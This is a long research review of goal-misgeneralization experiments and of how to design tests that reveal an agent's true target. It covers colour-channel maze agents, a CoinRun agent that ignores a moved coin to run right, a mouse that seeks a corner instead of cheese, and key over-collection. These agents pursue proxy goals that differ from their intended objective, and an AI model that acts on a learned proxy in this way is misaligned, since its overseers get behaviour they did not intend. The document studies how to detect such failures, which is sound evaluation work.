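An agent that relies on the green channel cannot see the red line, so it goes to the gem, and an observer concludes that it prefers colour to shape. A green line looks the same in the green channel as the yellow line from training, so the agent goes to the line, and the observer concludes that it prefers shape to colour. Both conclusions are wrong, and the agent used the same rule in both cases.

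This agent also cannot distinguish a green line from a yellow one. As with the frog and the pellet, we cannot tell from its choices between lines whether its goal is yellow lines and it mistakes green ones for them, or its goal is any line that shows up in the green channel.

### Black backgrounds and the regression

The channel explanation predicts that red and green lines will give similar spreads of results, with some agents choosing the line and others the gem. But hardly any of the first 100 agents preferred the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the textured backgrounds, because their colours are unevenly distributed over the three channels and an object can stand out in one channel but fade into the background in another. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines were much more alike. Plain grey backgrounds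 also removed the difference, but more agents navigated badly in those tests.

The agents on black backgrounds also chose between a red line and a green line, and they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels. If the choice of channel explains the original result, the agents that prefer green lines to red lines should also be the ones that prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because they hardly see red lines.

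The researchers used linear regression to predict each agent's preference for the gem over the red line from its preference for the green line over the red line. The fit explained 56% of the variance (R² = 0.56), a weaker relationship than they had expected. Measurement noise can explain little of the remaining 44%, because each agent ran 1,000 mazes and chance would usually shift its percentage by only a point or two.

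Some agents had apparently learned to detect more than a single colour channel. One of them, Agent-8894 (named after its training seed), preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that looked only for signal in the green channel would have chosen the gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that Agent-8894 may have learned both to detect the line shape and to prefer green, giving shape more weight.

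The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the goal appears only in the red channel. They expected these agents to agree with one another, but when given a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. The yellow line is identical to the training goal in the red channel, so the agents that chose the gem must have been responding to something else. The researchers do not explain this result.

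The extra green in the yellow line may have put some agents off. An agent that ignores an object will still sometimes step on it by accident, but in other tests, agents trained on the red line chose it over blue and green lines more often than they would have if they had merely ignored the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have perceived blue and green lines as walls. If so, a lure can repel an agent because of a feature the experimenter added without thinking about it, and the result will look like a preference for the other lure.

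The arbitrary choice of channel therefore accounts for much of the apparent preference for colour over shape, but shape still accounts for some of it.

### Unusual agents among 512

For their largest test, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White has the maximum value in all three colour channels, so there were more ways to learn the task. Again, the agents differed only in their training seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, in 1,000 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it preferred and how quickly it reached one.

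Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating very well. Two other agents had trained on a white line but did not prefer it to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and did well in every test. Agent-2875 was drawn to purple lines, but when each line appeared in only one channel, it took longer than an agent moving at random.

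The researchers searched many measurements for anything unusual, so some of their findings will be due to chance. They acknowledge this about Agent-6406, which slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan. Its percentages were all between 45% and 50%, and this circular preference is almost certainly a statistical accident. But sampling error cannot produce a strong preference over 1,000 mazes.

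If one training run in 512 produces an agent like Agent-439, someone who trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of seeing one. Training ten agents is enough to find out whether they usually pursue the same target, and it would reveal the split between red-channel and green-channel agents, but it can't establish that every agent from the same procedure has the same target.

### Constructing the lures

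The network receives a yellow line as a red line in one colour channel and a green line in another. The red line used as a lure was meant to share only its shape with the yellow goal, but it also shared the red channel, and some agents could not see it at all. An experimenter therefore has to design and check a lure using the agent's own input, rather than how the lure looks to a person.

The first step is to list the goal's features as they appear in that input. For a yellow line on black, these include the values in each of the three channels, the diagonal shape, the number of pixels and the contrast with the background. The list should also include being an object, because the line was the only object in the yellow-line mazes, so an agent that went to anything other than walls and floor would have earned the full reward.

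Research on image classifiers shows the problem with considering too few cues. The common cue-conflict test shows a network an image that combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with elephant skin, and records which label the network gives. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that this forces a choice between shape and texture and may overlook other cues, such as colour. The textures in these images also included colours and pieces of outline, so a network that chose the "texture" label might have been using either of those.

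The experimenter then makes lures that each differ from the goal, a yellow line, in one feature. A green line differs only in lacking the red channel, and a yellow gem of the same size differs only in shape. If an agent treats the green line exactly like the goal, it probably does not need the red channel to recognize the goal. A red line differs from the goal in colour and a yellow gem differs in shape, so it is better to compare those two lures with each other only after the effect of each change is known.

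Changing one feature at a time can miss features that matter only in combination. For example, an agent that uses the green channel can detect an object's shape only if the object contains green. To find such cases, the experimenter has to make every combination of the features. Two shapes in the seven pure colours visible on black give 14 objects and 91 possible pairs. Testing all the pairs takes little compute at four steps per maze.

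*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a systematic version of this test for image classifiers. In training, features such as colour, shape and size all indicate the correct label. In the test, the network labels every combination of features, including those in which they indicate different labels. If small things, triangles and blue things each had a different label in training, the network's label for a small blue triangle shows which feature it uses. With simple shapes, three quite different types of network relied on colour almost completely, and this hardly varied over ten training seeds. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied on size instead.

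Brown and Young's maze agents, by contrast, gave more weight to shape than to colour. Brown and Young crossed four colours with six shapes, including one colour and two shapes absent from training. Each square of their maze was 16 pixels wide, which made shapes much easier to make out than in the original yellow-line mazes, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference. Crossing can also include features unrelated to the object itself. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025), which tested models that process both pictures and text, crossed colour and shape with camera angle.

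All the lures should be about equally large and easy to see. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained a standard image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the correct label. When the two were equally reliable, the network relied more on whichever object covered more pixels. When the circle was large enough, the network relied more on it even though the square was more reliable. Size therefore affects what a network learns as well as what it can detect afterwards, so it needs attention in both the training pictures and the test.

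Objects of the same size may not be equally visible to the agent. In Brown and Young's mazes the walls were black, and black attracted agents less than any other feature, even when their training goal was black. The agents trained on a black goal had learned to go by shape. To check visibility, the experimenter can produce a few hundred test images at the agent's resolution, split them into channels and count the pixels where each object differs from its background. If an object sometimes disappears, the experimenter can enlarge it or change the background, preferably before training so that the test images do not look unfamiliar to the agent.

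The agent should also be tested with each lure alone, to measure how often it reaches that lure. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network which recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape-bias score as one which recognizes 80% and 20%. They also found that many cue-conflict pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognize, so an apparent preference for one cue could mean that the other was illegible. Similarly, an agent in a maze might reach neither the gem nor the line in most trials, but reach the gem in four out of five of the trials where it reaches one of them.

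*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that conflict tests measure which cue wins when the two disagree, rather than how much a network depends on each in ordinary use. Even a strong preference in a well-balanced pair therefore doesn't show that an agent ignores the other cue. For example, an agent that always takes a yellow gem over a white line may still use shape to find yellow lines faster.

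Finally, the experimenter needs a control object that shares as little as possible with the goal. If the agent visits this object as often as it visits the yellow gem, the yellow colour did not attract it to the gem. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with a simulated robot arm that has to put a spoon on a towel. Some of the other objects on the table resemble the spoon, and others are unlike it in both looks and meaning.

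A blue gem may not work as a control for the yellow-line agents, even though it shares neither the line's shape nor its red and green channels. An agent that uses only the red or green channel would not see the gem, so it would pass it by even if its real target were "any object". Adding some red or green would make the gem visible, but it would then share a channel with the goal. One solution is to train new agents in mazes that also contain unrewarded objects of many colours and shapes, so that going to any object is no longer a good strategy. The results would apply only to the new agents, because the different training may have given them a different target.

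Another useful control is a maze in which the agent cannot see any objects. On black backgrounds, some of the agents trained by Ramanauskas and Şimşek reached invisible objects in an average of 38 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. The researchers do not know how these agents did it, but the same method would also bring them into contact with lures they were not pursuing.

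## Testing whether the agent pursues a place or direction instead of an object

A place can also act as a distractor. If the goal was always in the same spot during training, an agent could earn every reward by going to that spot and ignoring the goal. To test for this, the experimenter moves the goal and leaves its usual spot empty. An agent that still goes to the usual spot cannot have mistaken another object for the goal, because the spot is empty.

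An agent that goes to the right end of a level may be seeking the spot next to the end wall, or it may simply be moving right. Langosco and colleagues call the spot a location proxy and the habit of moving right a directional proxy. Moving the goal does not distinguish between these explanations, so the experimenter also has to change something else.

### The moved coin in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for testing how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left, and the only reward is a single coin at the far right, behind fixed and moving obstacles. The level ends when the agent takes the coin, hits an obstacle or runs out of time after 1,000 steps.

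Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

A running agent will touch some coins by accident, so its score means little without an accidental contact rate, which is how often it touches an object only because the object is in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard trained agent in *CoinRun* got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A blind agent that picked at random among three rightward moves got it almost as often, in 55.50%. The difference is too large to be chance, but the trained agent was also better at staying alive, so it would have touched more coins by accident.

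Shah and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing the same agents with the coin visible and with it invisible. The rewards, averaged over ten training seeds, were nearly identical. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have attracted the agent slightly.

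In one level that Armstrong and colleagues describe, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin still in view behind the agent. In the same situation, an agent that they had trained further to pursue the coin turned back and took it. The first agent therefore had a reachable coin on its screen and plenty of time to take it, so it is hard to argue that it was pursuing the coin but had run past it too quickly.

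The agent may not have registered the coin at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent hand over to an expert agent whenever it was uncertain about its next move. The agent handed over most often at the far right wall and rarely when it met the moved coin. In training, the level ended as soon as the agent reached the wall and took the coin, so it had no practice at what to do next. That could explain its uncertainty at the wall without any surprise at the missing coin.

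Trinh and colleagues also trained two helper networks on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. The helper that received the screen image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received only the agent's internal activations called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and seemed to respond to ledges rather than the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the activations probably do not represent the coin. This evidence is only suggestive, because the second helper could have failed to use information that was there.

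*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses CoinRun to illustrate a test of intention. If an agent intends an outcome, it should change its behaviour once that outcome is guaranteed. The standard agent runs to the end whether or not the coin is guaranteed, so it does not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places stops heading for the end if the coin is directly in front of it, so it does intend to get the coin. This difference would be hard to observe in the actual game, because an agent that merely runs right also touches a coin directly in front of it, which ends the level, so it would be better to put the coin behind the agent.

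### Random coins in 2% of training levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end in the test. Adam Shimi noted that the failure rate fell to about a third, in a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the same experiments. Randomizing the coin's place in a larger share of levels reduced the rate further.

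An agent that ignores the coin loses very little reward in this kind of training. If it misses about 40% of randomly placed coins, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did, it loses 40% of the reward in 2% of the levels, or 0.8% of the total reward. That small loss was apparently enough to change what the agents learned.

When Shah and colleagues spread the coins over only the last fifth of each training level, the agents still learned to collect coins anywhere. They did not simply learn to search the end of the level, even though they never saw a coin near the start in training.

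The amount of variety needed depends on the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a maze task in which the cheese was usually in one corner, and standard training kept producing agents that went to the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had cheese elsewhere. In another of their tasks, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% figure from CoinRun should therefore not be used as a general threshold.

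Agents trained with the coin in varied positions are a useful control for a lure test. If they have the same kind of network as the standard agent and reach the moved coin, the coin must be visible enough and the levels must be solvable, so the standard agent's failure must come from what it learned.

### A wall the agent could run through

In the standard test levels, an agent that goes right behaves the same as an agent that goes to the end wall. Making the end wall passable distinguishes the two, and the agent ran through it all 114 times. If the agent had a 3% chance of stopping at the wall or coming back to it on each run, the chance of 114 straight passes would have been only about 3%.

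The network's value estimate suggested a different target. The network outputs a policy, which chooses moves, and a value estimate, which predicts future reward and is used in training to evaluate how moves turned out. On 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, the value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin had no discernible effect on it. In the levels with a passable wall, the estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, just before it ran through.

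Training for the coin had therefore produced a policy that went right and a value estimate that favoured the wall. The two can differ because the agent does not use the value estimate to choose its moves. Anyone relying on the value estimate alone would have predicted the wrong behaviour in all 114 cases.

The result favours "go right" over "go to the wall", but the evidence is weaker than the count makes it look. In training, a solid wall stops an agent that keeps pressing right, so a wall-seeking agent never needs to learn to stop. It also never needs to learn to turn back, because the level ends at the coin. Such an agent might run through a passable wall because it had never encountered one. "Go to the rightmost point of the level" also fits the result, since the passable wall no longer marks that point.

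Whether the agent is going right or heading for a wall, we still don't know how it chooses its moves. It could hold one key and jump when an obstacle is close, or it could compare sequences of jumps and pick the one that takes it farthest. CoinRun is poorly suited to distinguishing these methods because its levels run in one direction and seldom offer a choice between long routes.

The mismatch between the policy and the value estimate is evidence that the agent was not looking ahead for the state with the highest value estimate, since an agent doing that would have stayed at the wall. The agent could still have been searching for a way to get farther right.

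### Cheese in the upper right corner

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in mazes, based on an idea from Evan Hubinger. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. In the test, the cheese could be anywhere, and the mouse ignored it and went to the empty corner.

"Go up and right" describes this behaviour less well than "go right" describes the CoinRun agent's. The mazes have no loops, so only one route leads to the corner, and it often starts by heading away from the corner. A mouse that only moved up or right would get stuck in the first dead end, so this mouse, like the yellow-line mouse, must have used either search or a better rule.

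The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region at the upper right, varying the region from 1 to 16 squares across. As the region grew, the agents got better at reaching cheese in fully random positions, but they continued to use location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese. In a region five squares across, for example, the corner is only one of 25 squares where the cheese could appear.

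An agent can still do well in such a region by heading for the corner and turning towards the cheese when it gets close. It would then have learned something about both the place and the object. Mini and colleagues studied an agent trained with a region of this size. It went to the corner in some test mazes and to the cheese in others, and a later statistical analysis related where it went to distances in the maze.

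This kind of mixture doesn't show up in a single success rate. An agent that finds the cheese only near the corner can have the same average as one that finds it half the time everywhere, though the two have learned different things. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead mapped the agent's score at each of 122 cheese positions, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed. Agents succeeded over a larger part of the maze when their training included more cheese away from the corner.

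Their mazes also rule out poor visibility as an explanation. Shrinking the picture often erased the goal in the yellow-line mazes, but here the network received the position of the cheese in a separate layer of its input, where nothing could cover or blur it. An attempt ended only when the mouse took the cheese or after 128 steps, so a mouse that went to the corner first could still have gone on to the cheese.

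### Keys in the inventory display

In the keys-and-chests experiment, which Matthew Barnett first suggested, chests were plentiful during training, so a policy that gathered every key it could find and visited chests along the way did well. In the test, keys were plentiful instead, and collecting them all only delayed the reward. The experiment also produced a distractor by accident. The inventory display showed pictures of the collected keys, and the agent occasionally chased them although it could not pick them up.

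The design of the test probably made the pictures more conspicuous. In training, the agent always had a chest to open with a key, but in the test, surplus keys piled up in the display. Once the agent had collected all the keys in the maze, the only key-like things left were the pictures in the display.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's target as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Shimi suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" and asked whether the agent opened every chest when it didn't get stuck at the display. Both descriptions fit an agent that chases the pictures of keys in the display while chests remain unopened, because such an agent always has more keys to collect. Recording what the agent does after it collects the last real key, with the display hidden, would help show which description is right.

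This lure is unusual because the agent can't reach it. An agent that planned its route and knew which squares it could enter would find no path to the pictures, and might open a chest instead. Spending the rest of the episode trying to reach them looks more like following a visible feature than planning a route. But an agent could do the same if it planned with a faulty map that showed the pictures as part of the maze.

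The inventory display was always at the top right, so its appearance is also confounded with its position. An experimenter could move the pictures to another corner and see whether the agent follows them, then replace them with a number. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a version of the task that puts the inventory in its own layer of the input, separate from the keys in the maze. Agents given standard training still collected too many keys, so over-collecting does not depend on a misleading display.

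### Changing one thing at a time

To test whether the agent pursues a place or direction, the experimenter moves the goal and leaves its old place empty. The new location should be off the agent's route to the old place, because otherwise an agent heading there could reach the goal by accident. Repeating the test with an invisible goal measures how often such accidental contact happens. The same test works for a robot arm that might reach for the spot where a cup used to stand.

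If the agent still goes to the old place, the next step is to remove or alter the landmarks there, one at a time. In CoinRun the main landmark is the wall. In a maze it might be the corner, which the experimenter can remove by adding corridors above and to the right of it. A mouse that then stops at the old corner's position is pursuing a location, while one that goes on to the new corner is pursuing corners or a direction.

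Mirroring the level reverses the direction of travel. The table gives the predictions for CoinRun, assuming that the agent is competent in every version.

| Change to the level | Target is the coin | Target is the end wall | Rule is "go right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin moved away from the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the wall | Goes to the wall |
| Coin moved and wall made passable | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall or returns to it | Runs through the wall |
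| Level mirrored, with the coin and end wall on the left | Goes left | Goes left | Stays at the right edge |

It is least safe to assume the agent is competent in the mirrored level. An agent that has always travelled right may never have learned to jump to the left, so if it stays at the right edge, it might be unable to do anything else. Training it on mirrored levels would not solve this, because "go right" would no longer earn the reward and the agent would probably learn something different. The experimenter can instead check its skills in ordinary levels where it must first make a short detour to the left. Mazes are easier to mirror fairly, since a mouse practises moving in all four directions.

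Every altered level needs a check that the agent can still navigate it. Langosco and colleagues counted the levels in which the CoinRun agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it missed the coin and reached the end. Only the second count is evidence of a different target. If an altered level has no obvious end, the experimenter can write two simple scripted agents, one that goes to the goal and one that goes to the old place, and compare the trained agent's paths with theirs. If the trained agent's paths resemble neither, the change may have broken its ability to navigate, and a milder change is worth trying first.

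## Arranging distances and walls so that the explanations disagree

Moving a goal can show what an agent is heading for, but not much about how it picks its moves. To test that, the experimenter has to place the walls so that feature-following and search lead to different first moves.

### Detour tests on animals

The idea comes from animal psychology. In the 1910s Wolfgang Köhler put food behind a wire fence, where chimpanzees, dogs and chickens could see it but had to move away from it to get around the fence. He thought an animal that took the detour without hesitation must have worked out the route beforehand. The dogs and chimpanzees usually succeeded, while the chickens often tried to go straight through the fence. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, count at least 127 such studies since then, on at least 96 species.

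Their review also describes a well-known confound, which is that an animal may know the way round and still fail because it can't resist going straight for food it can see. Many species do better when the barrier is opaque or the food is farther away. Many researchers therefore now use detours to measure impulse control. Success is also hard to interpret. In one task, the goal went out of sight and only two of four compartments led to it. Robots with no built-in map and no stored goal position did about as well as chicks, and 22 of 24 chose a correct compartment.

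*Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. Each spider stood on a tower from which it could see lures made from prey spiders at the end of one walkway and pieces of leaf at the end of another. To reach the lures, it had to climb down and first walk directly away from them. Once it had left the tower, the researchers removed the lures and leaves so that it could not steer by sight. Without any practice, 251 spiders chose the correct walkway and 15 chose the wrong one.

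This test doesn't work on an agent without memory, because the agent will treat a maze whose lure is gone as one that never had a lure. The experimenter can instead vary how strongly the lure attracts such an agent, by making a clearly visible lure brighter or by moving it farther behind the wall without changing the length of the route. If the agent then completes the detour more or less often, something other than the route is affecting its moves.

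### Four layouts

In each of the following layouts, the agent starts at a fork and the experimenter records its first move.

The near-but-far layout contains two identical lures, so the agent's choice between them cannot reflect a preference for one kind of object. One lure is four squares to the east, but a wall closes the east corridor after two squares. The open route to this lure starts to the west and takes 16 steps. The other lure is eight squares to the north, at the end of an open corridor.

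The turn-away layout simplifies the three-exit junction by keeping only the eastern lure and closing the northern corridor. The agent can go east into the dead end or west, away from the lure.

In the blocked-route layout, two corridors form a ring with a lure on the far side. The agent can reach the lure in 12 steps through one corridor or 20 through the other. The experimenter tests the agent in the open ring, then adds a wall in the shorter corridor, six steps from the fork.

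In the stepped layout, the real goal is 12 steps along one arm and a lure is along the other. The experimenter folds the lure's corridor to lengthen the route to the lure from 4 to 20 steps, in increments of four, while keeping the lure four squares from the fork.

| Layout | Feature-following predicts | Search predicts | Ambiguous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near but far | East, towards the blocked lure | North, to the lure with the shorter route | North, if the agent merely avoids dead ends that are close by |
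| Turn away | East, then up against the wall | West at once | East and then back, because the agent may lack a route or may have one and be drawn off it |
| Blocked route | The same exit with and without the wall | A change of exit when the wall appears | The same exit, then a return from the wall, which also fits a search that looks only a few steps ahead |
| Stepped lengths | The same choice at every length | Fewer choices of the lure as its route grows | The lure every time, or the goal every time |

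If route length doesn't affect the agent's choices in the stepped layout, the result is ambiguous, because a planner may lose little reward by walking a few extra steps. Suppose an agent discounts reward by a factor γ per step, so an object worth r at a distance of n steps is worth r·γⁿ now. If the lure is worth half as much as the goal and the episode ends at the first object, the agent should take the lure only if it is more than ln 0.5 / ln γ steps nearer. With γ = 0.95, the value Brown and Young used to train their maze agents, that is about 14 steps. With γ = 0.999 it is 693, far more than a small maze allows. The experimenter therefore needs to know the discount factor used in training before treating indifference to route length as evidence against search.

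In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a stricter version of the blocked-route test on rats. Three paths of increasing length led to food, and the two shorter paths shared their last stretch. The rats learned to take the second path when a block closed the first. When the block stood on the shared stretch, most rats went straight to the third path, although the second had always worked before. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* reproduces these choices with simulated animals that learn the maze's layout and plan paths through it. In a lure test, a block on a shared stretch would likewise reveal an agent that only follows a rule for what to try next.

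Models that fall between following and search are also worth testing. de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, gave 9 rats, 18 people and simulated agents the same 25 barrier layouts. The habit-based agents stored only how good each move had been at each place, and often failed when the new route first led away from the goal. The tree-search agents looked ahead through a learned map and generally found better routes. The predictive-map agents stored which places tend to follow which, and used this without searching. They were the best fit in about 70% of human trials and 60% of rat trials. Tree search fitted both species much better than habit did, so comparing only those two models would have made the rats look like tree-searchers.

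### Three distances and the mouse's choice

Mini and colleagues used random mazes instead of designed ones. They ran the mouse trained with cheese in the top right 5×5 region in 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 mazes that had cheese outside that region and a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top right corner.

They then used logistic regression to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Three distances helped predict this: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The greater any of these was, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese. The accuracies below are for mazes not used to fit the regression.

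| Distances used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without steps to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance to cheese | 81.7% |
| None, always guessing "cheese" | 71.4% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most, which fits a mouse that learned partly to go to a place. The effect of the last distance is surprising, because a planner that discounts future reward should be affected by how many steps away the cheese is, but not by how close it is through a wall. If two mazes have the same route lengths, the planner should treat them alike, even if the cheese is just behind a wall in one and far across the maze in the other. The regression suggests that the mouse treats them differently.

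Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese. The mouse sees the whole maze at once, so nearby cheese is no easier to see than distant cheese. But in training, whenever the mouse had to turn off towards the cheese, the cheese was almost always close by, so the network could have learned closeness in the image as one condition for pursuing it. The network's convolutional layers combine neighbouring pixels first, which would make such a condition easy to represent. Mini and colleagues report that Turner had proposed looking for the effect before the project began.

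Even if the effect is real, it concerns which target the mouse chooses at the fork. A mouse could use visual closeness to decide whether to go for the cheese, then search for a route to it. So the effect is evidence against a simple planner with fixed values for the cheese and the corner, but not against search in general.

### Two distances that rise together

The serious objection is that, in random mazes, cheese that is far from the decision square in a straight line is usually also many steps away. The two distances correlate at 0.886, so few mazes help separate their effects in the regression.

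After a reader raised the problem, two members of the team, writing as Peli and Alex, examined it in a follow-up post by calculating a variance inflation factor, which measures how much a variable's overlap with the others adds to the uncertainty in its coefficient. The formula is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variable's variation that the other variables predict. For two variables with a correlation of 0.886, R² is about 0.785 and the factor is about 4.65. Peli and Alex got 4.64 and 4.66, and they treat anything above 4 as a warning. The 5,239 mazes therefore give about as precise an estimate of each coefficient as 1,100 mazes with uncorrelated distances would.

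That is still a fair number of mazes, and the coefficient for straight-line distance stayed negative across 2,000 random splits of the data and 200 random choices of variables. But the splits reuse the same mazes, so they would tend to agree even if the effect were a fluke of that batch. A second batch of 10,000 runs was a better check, and most of the results replicated. However, leaving straight-line distance out of the three-variable regression no longer reduced its accuracy. This surprised Peli and Alex, and they could not explain it.

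Accuracy can miss the effect of a variable that changes the mouse's probabilities without changing which outcome is more likely. Mini and colleagues also repeated the regression for 13 networks, including the main one, whose training regions ranged from 3 to 15 squares across. The coefficient for steps was negative in all 13, while the coefficient for straight-line distance was negative in nine, zero in three and slightly positive in one. The zeros are weak evidence that straight-line distance has no effect, because each regression used only about 550 mazes and its penalty on large coefficients tends to push the coefficient of one of two overlapping variables to zero.

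The regression could also show a false effect of straight-line distance because it assumes that every extra step lowers the log-odds of reaching the cheese by the same amount. If the first few steps matter more than later ones, including straight-line distance can improve the fit by compensating for this error, even if the mouse ignores that distance.

The case for the number of steps is much stronger, although leaving it out made the regression only half a percentage point worse. Peli and Alex edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and this reliably made the mouse less likely to step towards the cheese at the decision square. They looked at the first move, so the result cannot be due to a noisy mouse getting lost on a long route. Edits that changed only the straight-line distance were harder to make, and they describe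 the results as "mixed and limited" and their evidence for this effect as weak. Turner came to think that the effect should not have been a headline result.

### Mazes that separate the two distances

An experimenter can remove the correlation altogether by designing the set of mazes. Suppose the cheese is 12 squares left of the top right corner and 4 squares down in every maze. In half of the mazes, the decision square is 12 left and 8 down from the corner, which puts it 4 squares from the cheese. In the other half, it is 8 left and 12 down, about 9 squares from the cheese. Both decision squares are √208 (about 14.4) squares from the corner. For each decision square, the experimenter places the walls so that the route to the cheese is 16 steps in half of the mazes and 24 in the other half. The route to the corner is the same length in every maze.

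The two distances to the cheese now have a correlation of zero, so their inflation factor is 1. The distance from the cheese to the corner never changes, so it can't affect the comparison. If the mouse takes the cheese more often from the nearer decision square at both route lengths, the straight-line effect is real. With 1,000 mazes of each of the four types and a mouse that takes the cheese about 70% of the time, the standard error of this comparison is about 1.4 percentage points, so a difference of five points would be clear. Reflecting half of the mazes in the diagonal through the corner swaps "up" and "right", which balances out a preference for either direction.

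A further change would separate two possible effects of the cheese's closeness that random mazes mix together. In some mazes, the corridor facing the cheese should be a dead end, and the open route should start by leading away from the cheese. If closeness only makes the mouse more likely to choose the cheese as its target, moving the cheese closer should make the mouse take the open route more often. If closeness steers individual moves, moving the cheese closer should make the mouse enter the dead end more often.

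All of these results would still be about cheese, the real goal in training. They would show how the agent chooses between the cheese and the place where the cheese used to be, but it might choose differently if a lookalike replaced the cheese. Nobody seems to have published a version that makes this replacement and controls the distances.

Brown and Young come closest, since their agents chose between objects that shared the goal's colour or shape in mazes with random walls. But they placed the objects at random and did not vary the direct distance separately from the distance along the open route. Each square of their 8×8 mazes had only a 20% chance of being a wall, so the open route was probably seldom much longer than the direct one. Even with their many trials, it would be hard to separate the effects of the two distances afterwards.

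Some of the software for a better test already exists. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a version of the cheese maze that computes the shortest path from the mouse to the cheese and can add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square. An experimenter could apply these edits until a maze has the required distances. The agents would need a different input, though, because the current one encodes the cheese in a separate layer, so no other object can resemble it.

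### Heuristics that pass detour tests

In mazes without loops, like the original mouse's, only one route leads to a lure behind a wall, so an agent can find its way there without comparing routes.

One method that works is dead-end filling, which repeatedly fills in every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the target, until none remain. In a maze without loops, the squares still open form the route. An agent that used this method would pass the turn-away test. It would also change exits in the blocked ring, because the wall turns the shorter way into two dead ends. Only the open ring would show that the agent wasn't comparing distances, since both ways round stay open after the filling and the method doesn't favour the shorter one. The experimenter should therefore make the longer way start towards the lure, so that an agent can't get the right answer just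 by approaching the lure.

A neural network can learn something very close to this. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) examines a network that draws the solution to a maze from a picture of it. The network is not a reinforcement learning agent, and nobody tested it with lures. It was trained on 9×9 mazes without loops. Given enough computing steps, it solved every loop-free test maze up to 99×99, which looks like strong evidence that it learned a general method for finding routes.

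When the researchers added loops to the mazes, the network's accuracy fell rapidly, and extra computing steps did not help. Its wrong answers contained whole loops, which dead-end filling would also leave. Over 143,000 mazes, with and without loops, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including the mistakes. But the start was a dead end in every training maze, and when it had several open neighbours instead, the network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes dropped from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved them. Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may explain the failures, and ask whether such networks learn the simplest method that fits their training mazes.

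Dead-end filling uses the whole layout, so it is much closer to search than to approaching a colour. Wall-following needs far less information about the layout, and it also leads to every lure in a maze without loops. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) reports that blind agents learned to follow walls when they had to navigate unfamiliar surroundings. An agent trained in a single environment with fixed coordinates memorized the shortest paths instead of following walls.

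A mouse that can see has less need to follow walls, though Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that it does so as a fallback when the goal is invisible. Counting steps helps to detect wall-following, because the mouse will go in and out of the dead ends along its wall. Mirroring the maze also helps, because a searching mouse will take the mirror image of its earlier route, while a mouse that always follows the left wall may take a different one. A maze with loops provides a stricter test. If the lure is beside a free-standing block of walls in the middle, a mouse that follows the outer wall may circle the maze forever without reaching it.

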